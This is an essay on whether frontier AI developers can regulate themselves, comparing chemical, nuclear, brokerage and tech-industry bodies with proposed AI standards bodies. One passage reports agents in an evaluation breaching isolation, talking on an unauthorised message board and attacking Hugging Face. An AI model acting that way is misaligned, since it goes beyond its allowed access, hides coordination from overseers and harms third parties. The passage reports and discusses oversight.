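In an invented example, skipping the test earns the developer $100 million, the body catches half of all offenders, the fine is $500 million and resigning costs $50 million. A developer that was caught would resign rather than pay the fine, so the expected cost of breaking the rule is 0.5 × $50 million = $25 million, and the developer skips the test. Doubling the fine wouldn't change this. Even if the body caught every offender, the expected cost would rise only to $50 million, which is still less than the $100 million gain. But if resigning cost $500 million, the expected cost would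 be $250 million with the original inspection rate, and the developer would run the test.

Companies also follow rules out of habit or pride, which the formula omits, but it still explains a good deal about why some older industry bodies changed their members' conduct more than others.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide owned the plant. A few years later the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started. Every member had to commit to a set of principles and six codes of practice, on subjects such as preventing pollution and responding to emergencies. In the early years members assessed their own progress. The association could in theory expel a company that ignored the codes,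 but it apparently never did.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their releases of certain chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and scored each company by how far its plants were above or below that estimate. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

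Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same sector. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

Self-selection may have affected this result, and the codes may have prevented accidents without reducing routine pollution. But a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013), reached a similar conclusion. It compared members' plants with similar plants of non-members between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%.

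Penalties also seem to affect who joins. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Jennifer Nash, 2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that worse performers were more likely to join unless the programme had explicit penalties. The chemical association has since made its members hire outside auditors to certify their management systems. This addresses inspection, but does not by itself change what a member would lose by leaving.

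### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has much more influence over its members. US electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators spends roughly two weeks at a plant. They watch crews at work, read records and interview managers, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but the political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* that it reveals them at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it.

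A bad rating also costs money. The industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. Each operator therefore has a direct financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors.

The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects plants separately from INPO and can close them. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to change. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that its corporate management was at fault, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure evidently worked much better once the regulator had acted.

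In 1980, American reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they could have generated, and since the early 2000s they have produced around 90%. Emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from several a year to fewer than one. Nobody knows how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the Commission tightened its own rules over the same period and owners had commercial reasons to run their plants better. INPO's inspections also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the Commission had noticed.

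Most of the electricity companies that founded INPO had local monopolies at the time, so an engineer visiting another company's plant wasn't visiting a competitor. AI companies would have trouble copying this. The US commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted oil companies to set up a similar body, but recognised that they compete and guard their technology more closely than electricity companies do. The same is true of AI developers, perhaps even more so, because a visitor could learn in an afternoon how a rival trains its models.

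### Compulsory membership for stockbrokers

The law solves the problem of resignation for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). With few exceptions, a US firm that buys and sells securities for the public must be a member. A firm that resigns must give up that business, so the cost of leaving in the formula is close to the value of the whole firm.

FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, examines them, and can demand records and testimony. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and bar individual brokers from the industry. Its members fund it, but its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) explains that the SEC in effect contracts out oversight of brokers to FINRA. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In a preliminary ruling in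 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body with this much power over companies needs a public body above it, for both legal and political reasons.

FINRA's supervision has not eliminated misconduct among US financial advisers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, about a third of whom were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. These figures don't show what would happen without FINRA. Researchers could calculate them only because FINRA makes firms disclose such records, and nobody could do the same for AI companies today.

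FINRA's power is also limited by its jurisdiction. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business that FINRA said it had no authority to examine. The SEC had that authority and also missed the fraud.

### Outside assessors at technology companies

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the closest precedent in the technology industry. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human-rights groups, academics and investors. Politicians and activists had criticized American technology companies for helping the Chinese government censor the internet and identify dissidents. Members promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or the removal of content.

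Every two or three years, an outside assessor examines how each company has carried out that promise. The company chooses the assessor from a GNI-approved list and pays for the work. The assessor reviews the company's policies and looks closely at a selection of real government demands. GNI's board, which includes company and non-company members, reads the confidential report and decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the principles and is improving over time. The public gets a summary.

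Companies appear to pass GNI's assessments every time. They may all deserve to, but almost any company with a compliance department could meet the standard of "good-faith efforts." The assessments do let civil-society groups see decisions that companies normally keep private, and someone at each company has to prepare for them. But GNI can do little to penalize a company beyond issuing a bad finding and eventually expelling it, and members could leave without losing customers.

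Critics of the Global Network Initiative have focused on information its assessors can't see. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group and founding member, resigned in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the National Security Agency. US secrecy rules had barred member companies from telling other members about some of the government's demands, so the Foundation could no longer rely on what the companies told it. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left in 2016, dissatisfied with the lack of clear standards for judging companies. Frontier AI developers could face the same secrecy problem, because a test that shows how a model could help attack a power grid may become classified.

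### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body with some of FINRA's features. It would operate under federal oversight, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of its funding, since it would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power.

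The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Models that scored lower, including most of those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

At first, labs would voluntarily share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Labs would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them private so nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be released in the United States. In a serious situation, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among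 the labs.

In the voluntary stage, a company could hand over its model two days before launch and still be within "up to 30 days". Hassabis gives no date for moving to the compulsory stage and no measure of how reliable the tests must be first, so labs that liked the voluntary arrangement could delay the move by continuing to find faults in the tests.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to skip that stage. He favoured a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, objected that Hassabis had proposed a body to find out whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". That is true of the first stage, but a little harsh on the whole plan,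 since the final stage would keep a failed model off the American market. Even then, a model that never goes on sale can still do damage inside the company that made it.

In the same month, for example, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A review in the month before release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing. An inspector would have needed access to OpenAI's internal test environment, much as INPO's teams have access to a control room. Hugging Face also had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

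### The stalled federal version

The White House was already working on something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal. AI companies and Wall Street firms would both have helped set the standards.

The companies had their own reasons to want a regular procedure. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. For them, a body with published tests would be more predictable than an official who could intervene without warning. The use of export controls also showed that the government could put heavy pressure on a developer without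 a new institution, although those controls were designed for foreign trade and not for judging whether a model is safe.

Officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported. The draft didn't get enough support inside the administration. Even if President Trump had signed it, the body might have been much weaker than FINRA. Congress required brokers to join such an association, and an executive order probably couldn't require AI companies to join one without a statute.

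### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan

The three companies then went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

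In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reports that the planned Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. According to ETV Bharat, it would also turn the companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test advanced models.

Certifying auditors may be the most immediately useful of these. The White House Accord's signatories are due to hire external auditors soon, and so far each can decide for itself who is qualified. A certificate would help only if the Authority sometimes refused to issue one, for example to a firm that earned most of its income from the developer it was auditing.

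The companies had still not settled several basic matters in September:

- **Leadership.** They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden.
- **Testing.** They were considering whether the Authority should test models itself or leave that to others.
- **Enforcement.** They had not set out what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

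The reports also leave open how many directors would come from outside the industry and whether other developers could join. Membership matters because a body with three members can do nothing about a fourth company that releases a dangerous model.

The Authority does not seem to have started work. A news aggregator claimed in October that the companies had formally launched it, but none of them appears to have announced this. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from early December, reviews the companies' latest calls for regulation and doesn't mention the Authority. It says there has been "no real enforcement" since Amodei's essay in September. The Authority is therefore best treated as a plan, with only a few weeks left to meet the earlier of its two target dates.

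### How the plan compares with the precedents

The table compares the planned Authority with the four older bodies. The entries for Responsible Care describe the programme in the 1990s, when King and Lenox studied it.

| Body | Inspection | Penalties | What a member loses by leaving | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Self-assessment | Expulsion, apparently never used | Reputation and the association's services | Environmental agencies, which did not supervise the programme |
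| INPO | Peer teams at each plant about every two years | A bad rating in front of other chief executives; higher premiums | The industry's insurance | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant |
| FINRA | Its own examiners, with a right to records | Fines, suspension, expulsion | The right to do business with the public | SEC, which approves rules and reviews penalties |
| GNI | An approved assessor every two or three years | A bad finding, eventual expulsion | Reputation | None |
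| Standards Authority (planned) | Certified outside auditors; its own testing undecided | Not set out | Not set out, probably reputation | None |

The companies took FINRA as their model, but the plan so far has more in common with GNI. The plan and GNI both rely on approved outsiders to do the checking, and no regulator supervises either one. The Authority could easily copy FINRA's industry funding and rule-writing, but FINRA's power comes from the law that stops a broker from leaving, and the Authority would have no such law.

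INPO is a more hopeful comparison because its members care little about expulsion and a great deal about insurance and each other's opinion. AI developers could try to reproduce some of this, for example by forming a mutual insurer that covers damage done by their models and charges more to members with poor audits. But the law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, while a large AI company can go without it. INPO could also always count on a regulator with the power to close a plant if peer pressure failed, as it did at Peach Bottom.

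The members could also create a penalty by contract. Suppose each deposited $500 million with a bank and agreed to forfeit it if an outside arbitrator found that it had released a model without the required tests. Resigning after a breach would not recover the money, so the fine and the cost of leaving would both be $500 million. In the earlier example, that is enough to make a developer run the test, even if the Authority caught only half of all offenders. The contract would have to penalise missing tests without restricting launch dates, because competition law makes joint promises about timing much riskier. The companies have proposed nothing of this kind. Whether they would accept it might be a good sign of how much power they want the Authority to have.

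### The arguments about a private body

Much of the case for the Authority rests on expertise. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the US government, has the skill and money to examine the most complex ones. The companies have both, but that is as much a reason to lend a public body engineers and computing power as to found a private one. Hassabis's original proposal would have done that, with industry paying and the government supervising.

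A private body may also be quicker and less exposed to politics. The law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, argued that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator that the White House controls. The worry about White House control is reasonable after a year in which the government's demands on developers changed several times. But it supports a body that is independent of both the White House and the companies, and the Authority would so far be independent only of the White House. Speed is also uncertain, since three companies that agreed in September on the need for a body had not announced one by the beginning of December.

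The companies can reply that a private body is the only option for now, since Congress has passed no law to create a public one. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took a similar view of the Accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), calling it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. A private body could develop tests that a regulator later takes over, but it could also give legislators a reason to delay creating that regulator. MSI Integrity's study of older initiatives suggests that founders should at least say in advance when the private arrangement will end, for instance by promising to give a public regulator the tests and records once one exists.

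*Conflict of interest* is harder to deal with. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for credit ratings on their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies that were lenient got more business. FINRA's safeguard is a board with more public members than industry members. That safeguard may not last, because public members' outside interests can change and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

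Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate the work into three parts. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. Evaluation would have its own finances. This would prevent a developer from paying for the definition of "safe" that it has to meet. The weakness is that the arrangement needs outside money every year, and foundations and governments can lose interest. The planned Authority would combine at least two of the parts, since it would write the standards and might also run the tests.

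They also point out that the evaluator now needs a company's permission to access models for each release. An examiner whom a company can turn away is in much the same position as GNI's assessors. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a very attractive target for foreign spies, a problem FINRA has never had.

Developers of open models have reason to worry about who writes the standards. All three founders keep the weights of their leading models private and offer those models as a service. If the founders required members to fix every critical weakness after release, a company that publishes its weights could not comply, because it can't recall them. Customers might then take the lack of a certificate to mean a model is dangerous. Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the board, but the September reports on the Authority don't mention any.

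David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, makes a related complaint about Amodei's plans for legislation. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, while businesses that use many small custom models can't. Exempting models below the frontier, as Hassabis proposed, would address most of this complaint. But it would also exempt smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which some safety advocates consider dangerous too. A fair standard for open models would probably focus on tests before release, including testing how easily someone could retrain the model to be harmful, because the developer can still decide not to publish it.

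The plan has no stated penalties, perhaps only because it is at an early stage. But penalties are hard to add later, because members then have to vote to subject themselves to them. The chemical association waited well over a decade before it required outside audits. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the record of the four older bodies mostly supports that view. The two with clear power over their members, INPO and FINRA, were both backed by a government agency.

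No American body can have the same power over foreign developers. Hassabis gives them only one reason to submit, access to the US market, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes, and a voluntary Authority could not offer or withhold even that. China has called instead for a global organisation open to every country.

### Putting the checkers under public authority

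Several proposals from late 2026 would supply the regulator that the Authority lacks. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would place independent verifiers or government evaluators under public authority. Verifiers are private organisations that the government approves and can stop approving, so specialists can move quickly while a public agency decides who is fit to do the work. Government evaluators are public employees who examine the models. Using them reduces the risk that a verifier will be lenient with a paying client, but the government then has to hire people whom AI companies can pay much more.

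Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October. NIST would write safety standards, and government and independent experts would test models continuously, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Independent auditors would have to verify that a developer met the standards before it released a model. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they need, so a company could not turn an examiner away.

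Amodei's latest plan for legislation, published at the end of November, also includes compulsory audits and evaluators who work inside the labs. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The wait would apply to models that nobody outside the company has seen, so it covers a gap in Hassabis's proposal.

California has gone furthest in practice. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The three companies planned to have the Authority certify auditors, and California will now do some of that work under public supervision. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom also released recommendations on 18 November for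 the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. A developer could not avoid such an order by resigning from a coordination body. Legislators would still have to turn the recommendations into law.
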